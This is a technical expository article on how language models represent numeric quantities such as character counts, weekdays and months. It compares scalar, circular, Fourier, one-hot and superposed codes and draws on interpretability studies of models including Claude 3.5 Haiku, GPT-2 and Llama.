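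The problem is that a near miss scores almost as high as a match. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) proves that for whole numbers from 0 to $T$, two different numbers score at most $1 - 1/\big(4(T^2+1)^2\big)$. For 149 and 150, the score is only about $10^{-9}$ below that of a match. Dividing both numbers by 150 first widens the gap to about $6 \times 10^{-6}$. The head would still have to multiply its scores by almost 200,000 to make a match score 1 higher than a near miss, and a lead of 1 gives a position only 2.7 times as much attention.

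A network can also compare two scalars without matching them in attention. A head can attend to the last line break, whatever the width, and copy the width to the current position. The next layer can then subtract the count from the width and apply a bump function to the difference. So the computation argument rules out only one way of comparing scalar codes, the way Claude 3.5 Haiku compares the count with the width.

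### Zero, absent or unsure

A scalar code of 0 can mean that the quantity is zero or that the text contains no such quantity. For example, a text that gives a temperature of 0 °C would have the same code as a text that never mentions temperature. The code is also ambiguous if the network scales the feature down when evidence is weak, because a count of 42 at half strength and a count of 21 at full strength are both represented as $21\,u$.

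When features are treated as directions, a feature's strength usually indicates whether it is present and how intensely. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) proposes a definition of linear representation based on this idea, in which scaling a vector changes only a feature's intensity, and changing the meaning requires changing the direction. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the character count similarly, taking the value from the nearest point on a curve and the model's confidence from the vector's length. A single graded feature uses the length to represent the value, so the length can't separately represent intensity or confidence.

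The confusion causes errors when features are in superposition. Suppose a network stores the character count as $v/150$ and filters out interference as in the pentagon example, with a bias of −0.4 and a ReLU. Every count up to 60 then becomes 0, as if there were no count. Without the bias, a false signal of 0.31 from a neighbouring feature adds about 46 characters to the count.

Shifting the zero point solves part of the problem. If the counts from 1 to 150 are mapped to values from 1 to 2, the network can reserve 0 for "no count". But a count of 150 at half strength then has a value of 1, the same as a count of 1 at full strength.

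The network needs a second direction to represent value and confidence separately. It can store $p\,(u_0 + v\,u_1)$, where $p$ is its confidence and $u_0$ marks the presence of a count. The value $v$ is the component along $u_1$ divided by the component along $u_0$, so a value of 42 stays the same at any confidence above zero. Each value has its own direction in a two-dimensional space.

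## A curve in a few dimensions

The simplest curve code is a circle. It gives each of the 150 character counts its own angle, in steps of 2.4°:

$$x(v) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi v}{150},\ \sin\frac{2\pi v}{150}\right).$$

A curve code places its values along a curve, which researchers call a feature manifold. The manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, which is 1 for any curve. Its extrinsic dimension is the number of dimensions the curve occupies, which is 2 for a circle and 3 for a helix. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, put both into one formula, $m(\theta) = \gamma(\theta)\,V + b$. Here $\theta$ is the intrinsic coordinate, $\gamma$ turns it into $k$ numbers, $V$ holds the $k$ perpendicular directions that these numbers multiply, and $b$ is a constant shift.

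A full circle puts 150 next to 1. This suits quantities that repeat, such as days of the week, better than line lengths. A network could avoid this by using only part of the circle. We keep the full circle because it has no ends to complicate the arithmetic, and Gurnee and colleagues also use a full circle in their toy models.

A single unit with a threshold can pick out any one value on the circle, a task that took three units with the scalar code. If the unit's weights are $x(42)$, its weighted sum for a value $v$ is the cosine of the angle between $x(v)$ and $x(42)$, which is 1 at 42 and 0.9991 at 41 and 43. Adding a bias of −0.9995 and applying a ReLU then gives a positive output only for 42.

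However, neighbours on the circle are only $2\sin(\pi/150) = 0.042$ apart, compared with 1.41 for any two values in a one-hot code. This is still wider than the spacing on a straight line, where vectors no longer than 1 can only run from −1 to 1 and neighbours are 0.013 apart. If noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in each direction, choosing the nearest value is right about half the time on the line and 96% of the time on the circle.

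A linear probe can score highly even when the values lie on an arc instead of a line. For values spread evenly over half a circle, the best linear readout of the value has an $R^2$ of 0.986, nearly the same as the score of the probe on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Adding circles of other periods

A network with more than two dimensions to spare can store the value on several circles at once. On a circle of frequency $f$, the values go round $f$ times between 1 and 150. Each such circle, a pair of directions that carry the sine and cosine of the quantity at one period, is a Fourier feature. With three circles, scaled so that the whole vector has length 1, the squared distance between two values that differ by $d$ is

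$$\frac{4}{3}\left(\sin^2\frac{\pi f_1 d}{150} + \sin^2\frac{\pi f_2 d}{150} + \sin^2\frac{\pi f_3 d}{150}\right).$$

For frequencies 1, 2 and 3 and $d = 1$, the three squared sines are 0.0004, 0.0018 and 0.0039, and the distance is 0.090, about twice the distance on a single circle. Frequencies 1, 7 and 40 give a much larger distance in the same six dimensions, but they have a drawback, shown in the last column.

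| Code | Dimensions | Distance from 42 to 43 | Smallest distance between any two values | Closest values to 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One circle | 2 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 41 and 43 |
| Frequencies 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 41 and 43 |
| Frequencies 1, 7, 40 | 6 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 23 and 61 |
| One-hot | 150 | 1.41 | 1.41 | All equally close |

With frequencies 1, 7 and 40, ten values are closer to 42 than its neighbors 41 and 43 are. Noise large enough to cause an error would most likely turn 42 into 23 or 61, which is much worse for line breaking than being off by one. These frequencies also make learning worse. When a training step on a line with 42 characters changes a readout's weights, the output for 61 changes by 79% as much as the output for 42, while the output for 43 changes by only 62% as much. With frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the output for 43 changes by 99.6% as much.

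The number of dimensions limits how dissimilar the values can be overall. If the 150 vectors have length 1 and occupy $n$ dimensions, the table of all their dot products has at most $n$ nonzero eigenvalues, which add up to 150. The squares of these eigenvalues therefore add up to at least $150^2/n$. This sum equals the sum of the squared dot products, so the average squared dot product is at least $1/n$, whatever the arrangement. Both six-dimensional codes reach this minimum of 1/6 exactly. Their total similarity is therefore the same, and the choice of frequencies only affects how it is distributed among pairs of values.

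Frequencies also determine what a linear readout can compute, because it can only add up the waves in the code. With frequencies 1, 2 and 3, it can produce only slowly varying functions of the value. Testing for even numbers takes one more dimension, the cosine at frequency 75, which alternates between 1 and −1. The sine at that frequency is always zero, so a code with a constant and every frequency from 1 to 75 uses exactly 150 dimensions. With suitable scaling, this code is a one-hot code viewed along rotated axes.

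Fourier codes have another advantage for comparing quantities. Adding 1 to the value rotates the three slow circles by 2.4°, 4.8° and 7.2°, whatever the value is. An attention head's weights can include such a rotation, so that its score is highest when the line width exceeds the character count by a chosen number. Heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do something similar. With frequencies 1, 2 and 3, a value that is off by one scores 0.004 below a match. This gap is small, but it is about 700 times the gap for 149 and 150 when a head compares them as normalised scalars divided by 150.

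### Ripples and ringing

Gurnee and colleagues compared the vectors for different character counts and found that similarity falls below zero and then becomes positive again as the counts get further apart, a pattern they call ringing. The curve also bends up and down as it goes round, which they call rippling. Both effects appear in two toy constructions they describe, which involve no language or line breaks.

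One construction starts with 150 vectors for points around a circle, each similar to nearby ones and at right angles to all the others. This is easy in 150 dimensions. For example, each value can activate ten features in overlapping bins that wrap around so that 150 borders 1. Then 42 shares nine of its ten features with 43, one with 51 and none with 52. When the vectors are scaled to length 1, these dot products are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.

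All the dot products together form a table in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are always sine and cosine waves around the circle. Each corresponds to one direction in the 150-dimensional space, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along that direction. In the bins example, the constant direction has an eigenvalue of 10.0, the two waves of frequency 1 have 9.9 each, and those of frequency 2 have 9.4 each, with eigenvalues continuing to fall at higher frequencies.

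Finally, Gurnee and colleagues keep the five directions with the largest eigenvalues and discard the other 145. In the example, this leaves the constant and frequencies 1 and 2. After rescaling the projected vectors to length 1, the similarities change as follows.

| Difference between values | 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 44 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in 150 dimensions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
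| Similarity in 5 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.02 | −0.24 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

A narrow peak with zeros on both sides takes many frequencies, because the fast waves have to cancel the slow ones everywhere except at the peak. Without the fast waves, the peak widens and the slow waves remain visible on either side. The same effect occurs in signal processing, where a sharp edge rebuilt from too few waves overshoots. These waves also give the curve its ripples. Frequency 1 traces a circle, and a higher frequency moves the curve up and down several times each time around the circle.

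The other construction is a simulation of 100 particles on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions. The particles have a fixed order around a loop. Each one attracts the six nearest on either side in that order and repels the remaining 87. The simulation moves them in small steps, with some friction, and puts them back on the sphere after each step. They settle into a rippled curve, where the similarity between two particles oscillates with their distance around the loop, although no oscillation was built into the simulation.

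This happens because the average squared dot product can't fall below 1/6 in six dimensions, so the repulsion can't bring every distant pair of particles to a right angle. A plain circle would use only two of the six dimensions, so the particles can get further apart if the loop bends into the other four. As the loop leaves a particle's neighbourhood, it passes the right angle and reaches the far side of the sphere, where its similarity to that particle is negative. The far side is crowded too, so later parts of the loop come partway back.

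Gurnee and colleagues found that narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions makes the curve bend more. In three dimensions, it forms a loop like the seam of a baseball. The simulation can get stuck in a poor arrangement, especially in three dimensions, where the loop may have to cross itself to reach a better one.

The researchers describe rippled curves as an optimal trade-off between the number of dimensions a quantity takes up and how well its values can be told apart. Their constructions support a narrower claim. Keeping the leading eigenvectors minimises the sum of squared errors between the five-dimensional similarities and the original table, and the particles reach at least a local optimum for the forces the researchers chose. Neither result shows that the curve minimises a language model's prediction error, which would also depend on the noise and on what later layers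 compute.

In the eigenvector construction, a single rotation of the five-dimensional space moves every value's point to the next value's point. A typical curve from the particle simulation has no such rotation, so an attention head couldn't use one to shift all the values along the curve. The curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is more like the eigenvector construction in this respect.

### Circles for days and months

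Researchers had found circular number codes in small networks trained only on modular arithmetic, which wraps around like a clock. In 2024, Engels and colleagues looked for circles in general language models. For this, they needed a definition that distinguishes a true circle from two independent features that happen to share a plane.

They call a multidimensional feature reducible if its coordinates can be rotated and shifted so that they split into two parts, $a$ and $b$, in one of two ways. The feature is separable if $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent, and their example is latitude and longitude. The feature is a mixture if some of the points lie in a lower-dimensional space where $b$ is constant and all the others lie outside it, as in a one-hot code. If neither split is possible, the feature is irreducible.

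Two independent scalars that each vary evenly fill a rectangle, where one coordinate gives no information about the other. On a circle of radius 1, a horizontal coordinate of 0.6 means the vertical one is 0.8 or −0.8. Rotating the circle doesn't remove this dependence. The circle isn't a mixture either, because a straight line meets it in at most two points, a negligible share of a continuous circle.

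For seven days, though, a line through two of the points contains two sevenths of them, so the strict definition would count seven exact points as a mixture. In practice, Engels and colleagues use two graded measures: the largest share of points close to any single line, and the smallest amount of information the two coordinates share under any rotation.

They applied these measures to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by sorting the latents of a sparse autoencoder into 1,000 clusters with similar directions. They then ranked the clusters by a combination of the two measures. The clusters for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century came 9th, 28th and 15th. The circles were clearest in the second and third principal components (the directions along which the data vary most, in descending order). The first component carried intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone.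 The angle around the cone gives the day, and the distance from the tip gives the intensity. The cone therefore represents value and intensity separately, which a single graded feature can't do.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. They then moved the activation vector to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation vector did. They also tried positions all over the plane in Mistral, and the answer depended on the angle.

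GPT-2 also has the circles, but it solved only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems, about as many as it would get by guessing at random. So a circle can form in a model that can't do the arithmetic the circle would be useful for.

The days formed clusters at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them, so Engels and colleagues tested phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In Mistral, the early phrase moved towards Sunday and the late one towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously.

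Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute that reading. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that adding a clock time shifts a day's position on the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", cause shifts of a similar size. They also moved the vector along the circle in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and the predicted hour barely changed. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

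Their other evidence comes from moving the vector around the circle at a constant speed. When they did this near the start of the model, the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. The same movement near the end of the model changed the output more smoothly. This may help explain why Bhalla and colleagues reported smooth changes when they steered the same model between days such as Wednesday and Thursday.

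These results are evidence against a continuous weekday circle, but not against the order of the days or the role of the angle, which are all a curve code needs. Weekdays take only seven discrete values, so a network trained on natural text has little need to represent points between them. The experiments don't show whether neighbouring character counts are equally discrete.

### Limited room or the statistics of text

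In the toy constructions, curves ripple because many values have to fit into a few dimensions. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) suggests that a curve bends because later layers need several functions of the value $z$, so it would bend even if dimensions were plentiful. An arc is enough if those layers only need to read $z$ itself. To make every polynomial of $z$ up to degree $p$ linearly readable, a network can store $1, z, z^2, \dots, z^p$ along separate directions, plus one more component to keep the vector at a constant length. The curve then winds through $p + 2$ dimensions.

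Modell and colleagues also prove that lengths measured along the curve are proportional to distances between values. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance that reflects how closely related they are, and assume that the similarity of two nearby vectors is a decreasing function of the squared distance between their values. For frequencies 1, 2 and 3, for example, the similarity of nearby counts is about $1 - 0.0041\,d^2$. By the theorem, the curve length is then $\sqrt{2 \times 0.0041} = 0.09$ per character, in line with the distance in the table.

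The spacing of values along a curve doesn't always match the numeric differences between them. On GPT-2's curve for the years from 1900 to 1999, the years were in almost perfect order, but their spacing matched the logarithm of $2019 - \text{year}$ rather than the calendar, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times the step from 1900 to 1901. Modell and colleagues chose 2019 because OpenAI released GPT-2 that year. They tried this scale after the calendar had failed to fit, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

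None of this explains where the distances come from. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive them from the text. They study word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word purely from which words appear near each other. The relevant statistic for words $i$ and $j$ is approximately

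$$M_{ij} = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that they occur together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their individual probabilities. The embeddings consist of the leading eigenvectors of this table, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues.

In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. Each row of the months' part of the table is then a shifted copy of the last, just as in the toy construction, and its eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. The embedding of the months is therefore a set of Fourier features. If the association between months decays exponentially, the amplitude of frequency $n$ is

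$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2\pi^2 n^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the distance over which the association falls to about 37%, in units of half a year. With $\sigma = 1$, frequency 2 has 27% as much variance as frequency 1, and frequency 3 has 12%. A plot of the two largest components shows a circle, and the faster waves appear as ripples in further dimensions. For quantities with two ends, such as historical years, the theory predicts an open curve made of similar waves. Karkada and colleagues confirmed these shapes in word embeddings and in large language models.

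Their proof assumes that the model has at least as many dimensions as the table has nonzero eigenvalues. The curve ripples even then, so ripples alone are not evidence that a model has too few dimensions. Ringing, where similarity falls with distance and then rebounds, is more informative. With enough dimensions, the dot products reproduce the table, so on a circle with exponentially decaying associations, similarity only falls with distance, even after subtracting the average vector. Similarity can rebound only if something removes the fast waves or if the associations in the text themselves rebound. Researchers can also cause ringing by projecting vectors onto a few principal components before comparing them.

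Karkada and colleagues deleted all direct associations between months from the table for 25,000 words and computed embeddings of 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out May because it has other meanings). Many other words are associated with a season, so "ski" links December to January even if the two months never occur together. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but number words such as "seventeen" were not.

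These embeddings did have limited room, with 25 times as many words as dimensions. Limited room and text statistics can jointly shape the embeddings, since the statistics determine the eigenvalues and the number of dimensions determines how many of the waves the embeddings keep. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* studies this combination in small networks that store which words occur in a text. Circular arrangements appear when the words are correlated and have to share dimensions, and they are more common if training penalises large weights.

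Training models of different widths on the same text could help distinguish the two explanations. If limited room shapes the curve, wider models should represent the quantity in more dimensions and similarity should fall off more sharply, approaching a one-hot code if the task rewards precision. If the text's statistics alone shape it, the similarities should stop changing once the model has room for all the waves in the table.

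They could also hold the width and the task fixed and change the text so that distant values of a quantity often appear together. If the statistical account is right, those values should move closer together on the curve, even if the task requires telling them apart. Deleting the associations between months was a partial test of this, but the seasonal words preserved the same statistics indirectly. A cleaner test would use invented words whose associations the researchers control completely.

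The existing evidence favours text statistics as the explanation for the circle of months. Word2vec and GPT-2 both represent the months in a circle, although word2vec does no calendar arithmetic and GPT-2 does it no better than chance. Character counts are harder for that theory to explain because they are not words. A line with 42 characters usually doesn't contain "42", so there is no table of how often 42 and 43 occur together. One could try to build a similar table from the words that tend to follow each count, but the proofs of Karkada and colleagues don't cover that case. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the similarity peak for character counts also narrows over the first few layers, and the ringing gets stronger. The training text is the same for every layer, so its statistics can't explain this change without an account of what the layers compute.

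## What each encoding costs

A code uses other resources besides dimensions. The table compares six codes for a quantity with values from 0 to $N - 1$. Each cell gives the figure for $N = 150$, then for $N = 10{,}000$.

| Code | Features | Dimensions | Features active at once | ReLU units to detect one exact value | Distance between closest values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 150 / 10,000 | 150 / 10,000 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1.41 / 1.41 |
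| Thermometer | 149 / 9,999 | 149 / 9,999 | up to 149 / up to 9,999 | 0 / 0 | 0.082 / 0.010 |
| One-hot digits | 22 / 40 | 22 / 40 | 3 / 4 | 1 / 1 | 0.82 / 0.71 |
| Scalar | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 0.013 / 0.0002 |
| One circle per digit | 3 / 4 | 6 / 8 | 3 / 4 | 1 / 1 | 0.36 / 0.31 |
| Curve in six dimensions | 1 / 1 | 6 / 6 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0.090 / 0.0014 |

The first four rows assume that feature directions are at right angles. A circle or a curve counts as one feature with several dimensions. The curve has frequencies 1, 2 and 3. The digit code for 150 values needs only two features for the hundreds. The distances assume that each code is scaled so that its longest vector has length 1.

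A zero in the fifth column means a linear readout is enough. The other codes need one to three ReLU units to detect a single value, and about $N$ units to detect every value separately.

One circle per digit fits 10,000 values into eight dimensions and keeps them more than 200 times further apart than the slow curve does. But it doesn't keep similar values together, so noise can turn 42 into 142 as easily as into 43. A linear readout also can't recover the value, as it can from one-hot digits, because no linear function of a point on a circle gives 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9.

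### Features can share dimensions

A common argument against one-hot codes is that they need too many features, one for each value. Gurnee and colleagues call $N$ orthogonal dimensions inefficient for representing a count from 1 to $N$. Llama 3 70B has 8,192 dimensions, according to *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026). One quantity with 150 values would take up less than 2% of them, but 50 such quantities would take up most of them, and one quantity with 10,000 values would need more dimensions than the model has.

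A network can have one feature per value without needing one dimension per value, because features can share dimensions in superposition. Elhage and colleagues describe a network in superposition as a noisy simulation of a larger, sparser one. The values of a single quantity are well suited to superposition because only one is active at a time.

To estimate the saving, suppose that the $N$ features have random directions in $d$ dimensions. The dot product of two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, positive or negative. There are about $N^2/2$ pairs of directions, and the largest overlap among them is about

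$$\sqrt{\frac{4 \ln N}{d}}.$$

*Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices* (2011) proves a version of this formula for large random matrices. Solving the formula for $d$ gives the number of dimensions needed to keep every overlap below a chosen limit.

| Largest overlap allowed | 150 values | 10,000 values | 1,000,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,004 | 3,684 | 5,526 |
| 0.25 | 321 | 589 | 884 |
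| 0.5 | 80 | 147 | 221 |

Orthogonal directions don't overlap, but they need one dimension per value. Random directions with an overlap of 0.1 need only about 5,500 dimensions for a million values, over 99% fewer, but they need about 2,000 for 150 values. They need fewer dimensions than orthogonal directions only when there are more than about 3,200 values.

A careful arrangement does much better than random directions. For example, we can add 50 vectors to the 100 axes of a 100-dimensional space. Their entries are all 0.1 or −0.1, with the signs chosen so that the 50 vectors are at right angles to each other. Each added vector has an overlap of exactly 0.1 or −0.1 with every axis, so 150 directions fit into 100 dimensions. Lloyd Welch proved in 1974 that the largest overlap among $N$ directions in $d$ dimensions is at least $\sqrt{(N-d)/(d(N-1))}$, so 150 directions with overlaps of at most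 0.1 need at least 61 dimensions.

*A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) compares estimates of how many nearly orthogonal directions fit in spaces of the size that language models use. In 768 dimensions, the estimate based on random directions gives about 7 with overlaps below 0.1, although 768 orthogonal directions exist. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma doesn't help at this size, because Luisto calculates that it guarantees more directions than dimensions only above about 29,700 dimensions. An upper bound based on surface area is more than $10^{100}$, which is too high to be useful. The true maximum is unknown, but Luisto puts the number achievable in practice between 1,000 and 100,000.

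For a single quantity, though, a limit of 0.1 is much stricter than necessary. If only the feature for 42 is active, with strength 1, its readout is 1 and every other readout is at most the largest overlap. With a limit of 0.5, a bias of −0.5 and a ReLU set all the other readouts to zero, and 150 values fit into about 80 random dimensions.

If 150 values are evenly spaced around a circle in two dimensions, neighbouring values overlap by 0.9991, and a single unit can still pick out 42. When exactly one value is active and there is no noise, any set of different directions works, however many values there are. The estimate for random directions fails well before the number of dimensions drops to two. For 150 values in fewer than 20 dimensions, it gives an overlap above 1, which is impossible. *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices* (2011)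 works out how the largest overlap behaves when there are this many vectors for the number of dimensions.

So noise and the needs of later layers determine how many dimensions a one-hot code takes, and the number of values alone doesn't.

Language models already use a packed one-hot code for their input. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, and exactly one enters at each position. Llama 3 70B has about 128,000 tokens for its 8,192 dimensions, and Gemma 3 27B has about 262,000 for 5,376. Luisto measured the cosine similarity of every pair of token vectors in several smaller models. The average was 0.27 in GPT-2 and 0.53 in DistilBERT, while random directions would average 0, so the token vectors in these two models are not nearly orthogonal. Part of this similarity may come from a component that all tokens share, which wouldn't make them harder to tell apart.

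### What sharing doesn't save

Packing the features into fewer dimensions removes the main advantage of the one-hot code, that a linear readout can compute any function of the value. A readout from 80 dimensions has 81 adjustable numbers, including its bias, so it can't produce arbitrary outputs for 150 values. The network needs ReLU units to separate the values first, as it does with a curve.

Each feature also needs its own weights. In a model with 8,192 dimensions, a unit that detects one value has 8,192 weights for reading the activation vector and another 8,192 for writing its result. Detectors for 10,000 values have 164 million weights in total, however tightly the features are packed. For comparison, the input embeddings of Llama 3 70B have about a billion weights.

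Packing also doesn't reduce the number of training examples needed if the directions are random. A training step on 41 also changes the output for 42, but in a random direction, so what the readout learns about one value is noise for the others. If a readout needs 100 examples of each value, it needs 15,000 examples for 150 values and a million for 10,000. A linear readout of a scalar only has to learn a slope and an intercept, however many values there are.

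The gap between the few dimensions needed and the many units and training examples needed is even wider when a network combines quantities. Two quantities with 150 values each have 22,500 pairs. Giving every pair its own feature at an overlap of 0.5 takes only about 160 dimensions, twice as many as for one quantity, because the packing estimate grows with the logarithm of the number of features. But computing these features takes 22,500 units, and training takes 2.25 million examples at 100 per pair. Two quantities with 10,000 values each would need only about 295 dimensions, but 100 million units.

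Interference returns when several quantities share the same dimensions. If $k$ features are active with strength 1 and no overlap is larger than $\varepsilon$, the readout of an absent feature can reach $k\varepsilon$, while that of a present one can fall to $1 - (k-1)\varepsilon$. A fixed threshold is certain to separate them only if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

With one quantity, any overlap between feature directions below 1 is fine. The limit drops to 1/3 with two quantities and 1/19 with ten. At one feature per value, ten quantities with 150 values each need 1,500 features, and keeping the overlap between random directions below 1/19 would take more than 10,000 dimensions.

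This is the worst case, in which all the false signals add up; usually they partly cancel. With ten random features active in 500 dimensions, the false signal has a standard deviation of 0.14, so a threshold of 0.5 lets through an average of 0.3 false features at a time. In 1,000 dimensions, that average falls below 0.0005. Sharing might therefore save a third of the 1,500 dimensions here, far less than it saves for a single quantity.

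Other features in the model cause the same problem. Gurnee and colleagues note that the subspace for the character count is less suited to sharing with unrelated features, because some count is active at almost every token. Although only one of the 150 values applies at a time, it can be active alongside features for topic, grammar or the next word.

### Counting tokens when the vocabulary is large

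Counting how often a token occurs is a useful test because the network has to add up many one-hot vectors. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers that receive a sequence of $n$ tokens and have to report how often the last token appears. In the sequence a, a, b, b, a, c, c, d, a, the answer is 4. The vocabulary has $m$ tokens and the activation vectors have $d$ dimensions.

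If $d$ is at least $m$, one layer is enough. Each token gets its own axis, and an attention head weights all positions equally, so its output is a histogram with one entry per token. A layer of $d$ ReLU units then selects the entry for the last token.

If $m$ is at least $2d$, this method makes errors whatever vectors the tokens have, because two of the vectors must overlap by at least $1/\sqrt{2d-1}$ (the Welch bound). With $d = 64$, that is 0.089. If a sequence contains 32 copies of each of these two tokens, an overlap of that size changes each token's count by $32 \times 0.089 \approx 2.8$. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the worst-case error grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{n}$.

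A second method needs far fewer dimensions but more neurons. The last token attends only to copies of itself, so with $c$ copies, each gets a weight of $1/c$, which the network inverts to get $c$. This works when $d$ is larger than about $\log m$, because attention can filter out the other tokens before adding anything up. However, the weights for 99 and 100 copies differ by only about 0.0001, and Yehudai and colleagues prove that a single layer of ReLU units needs a width proportional to $n$ to invert the weights accurately.

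Finding the count of the most frequent token is harder because the network has to track every token's count at once. For one layer with $h$ attention heads and numbers stored to $p$ bits, Yehudai and colleagues prove that the product $dhp$ must grow at least in proportion to the smaller of $m$ and $n$. Their proof uses sequences in which no token repeats within either half, so the highest count is 2 if the halves share a token and 1 if they don't. Telling these cases apart requires information about every token in the first half, and all of that information has to pass through the attention heads. The limit holds for any arrangement of directions, but it doesn't carry over to networks with more layers.

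The paper has a weaker result for deeper networks. According to its abstract, when the vocabulary size $m$ exceeds the dimension $d$, the weights must grow polynomially, which makes exact counting "practically unlearnable". But the power in the theorem is $m^{1/d}$. With 64 dimensions, this term rises from 1.07 for 64 tokens to 1.10 for 512, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a sudden change at $m = d$.

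The change was also gradual in experiments. Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions on sequences of 50 to 200 tokens, with vocabularies of 16 to 512. They report a strict drop at the threshold in their abstract but describe a steady decline in their results section. Errors rose with vocabulary size until the models did no better than guessing the average count. More dimensions delayed this, and so did more layers and heads.

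Four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, including Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, made more errors on longer sequences. A shortage of dimensions can't be the reason, because the sequences used only 2, 4 or 8 different tokens and the models have far more dimensions than that.

In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) independently studied almost the same task and reached a more optimistic conclusion. With 32 different tokens and sequences of length 10, some of their trained networks counted almost perfectly with fewer than 32 dimensions. Counts are whole numbers, so interference causes an error only when it pushes a count closer to a wrong number than to the right one.

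Their networks also need fewer dimensions when they have more hidden neurons. Without softmax, their construction with one hidden neuron would take 30 dimensions even with an ideal packing, which they couldn't find. With 32 hidden neurons, they built a working network with 12 dimensions. Adding softmax, which suppresses tokens that only partly match, reduces the number of dimensions needed to about $\log_2$ of the vocabulary size plus 2, or 8 for 32 tokens. They also built a network by hand that works with 4 dimensions, but it requires extremely precise arithmetic, and none of their training runs produced it.

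The two studies are easier to reconcile if the number of vectors added together matters as much as vocabulary size. Behrens and colleagues used much shorter sequences, and their networks also did worse with 30 tokens on the same training budget. Later theoretical work hasn't settled how many dimensions are necessary. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers can express any condition on token counts that combines polynomial inequalities, but Yehudai and colleagues point out that such results don't address the case where the vocabulary is larger than the dimension.

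### Where one encoding becomes another

If features point in random directions, the overlap between them doesn't reflect how close their values are, so 42 may overlap more with 117 than with 43. A network can avoid this by making neighbouring values overlap most, but the code is then no longer clearly one-hot.

Suppose a network has 150 one-hot features, and the overlap between their directions shrinks smoothly as their values get further apart. The activation vector for value $v$ is its feature's direction, $u_v$, so the network produces only 150 different vectors, which lie in order along a curve. Conversely, if we start with a curve code and call the point for each of the 150 values a feature, exactly one feature is active at a time, so this is a one-hot code in superposition. The activation vectors are the same under both descriptions, so every readout gives the same outputs.

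A continuous curve and a one-hot code could still differ in how they represent intermediate values. The curve has a separate point for 42.5, while a one-hot code could only represent it as half of $u_{42}$ plus half of $u_{43}$. On the six-dimensional curve for 150 values, these two vectors are only about 0.001 apart, so even a little noise hides the difference. For seven weekdays on a circle of radius 1, the corresponding distance is 0.1.

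The other codes also overlap. One-hot digits use ten features for each digit position, and if those ten share two dimensions, in order around a circle, the code becomes one circle per position. A short arc of a curve is almost a scalar code, because it is nearly a straight line plus a constant vector.

The number of features a quantity has depends on how we define "feature". For the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, it could be 1 if the whole curve counts as a feature, or 150 if each value does. Gurnee and colleagues also describe this curve with 10 latents from a dictionary.

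A formula doesn't remove the ambiguity. Bereska and colleagues define the effective number of features as

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is latent $i$'s share of the total activation. If a dictionary divides the character count evenly among 10 latents, $F$ is 10. If it uses one latent per value, and every value is equally common, $F$ is 150. Bereska and colleagues found that, with suitable regularisation, the measure settles down as dictionaries get larger. That makes it more stable than a simple count of latents, but it still depends on how the dictionary divides the curve.

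One possible way to compare encodings is to count every variable that later layers use. Suppose a network has 150 one-hot features at right angles to each other. Some later units read $u_{42}$ to test for exactly 42, and others weight each feature by its value to get the count. The later layers then use 151 variables, 150 for the exact values and one for the graded count.

With one feature per value, the activation vector for 42 is just $u_{42}$, the vector for that value's feature. Adding a term for the graded count would give the wrong vector, because the one-hot features already contain that information. So the features a model uses need not add up to its activation vector, and a feature total that includes both the graded count and its individual values may count the same information twice.

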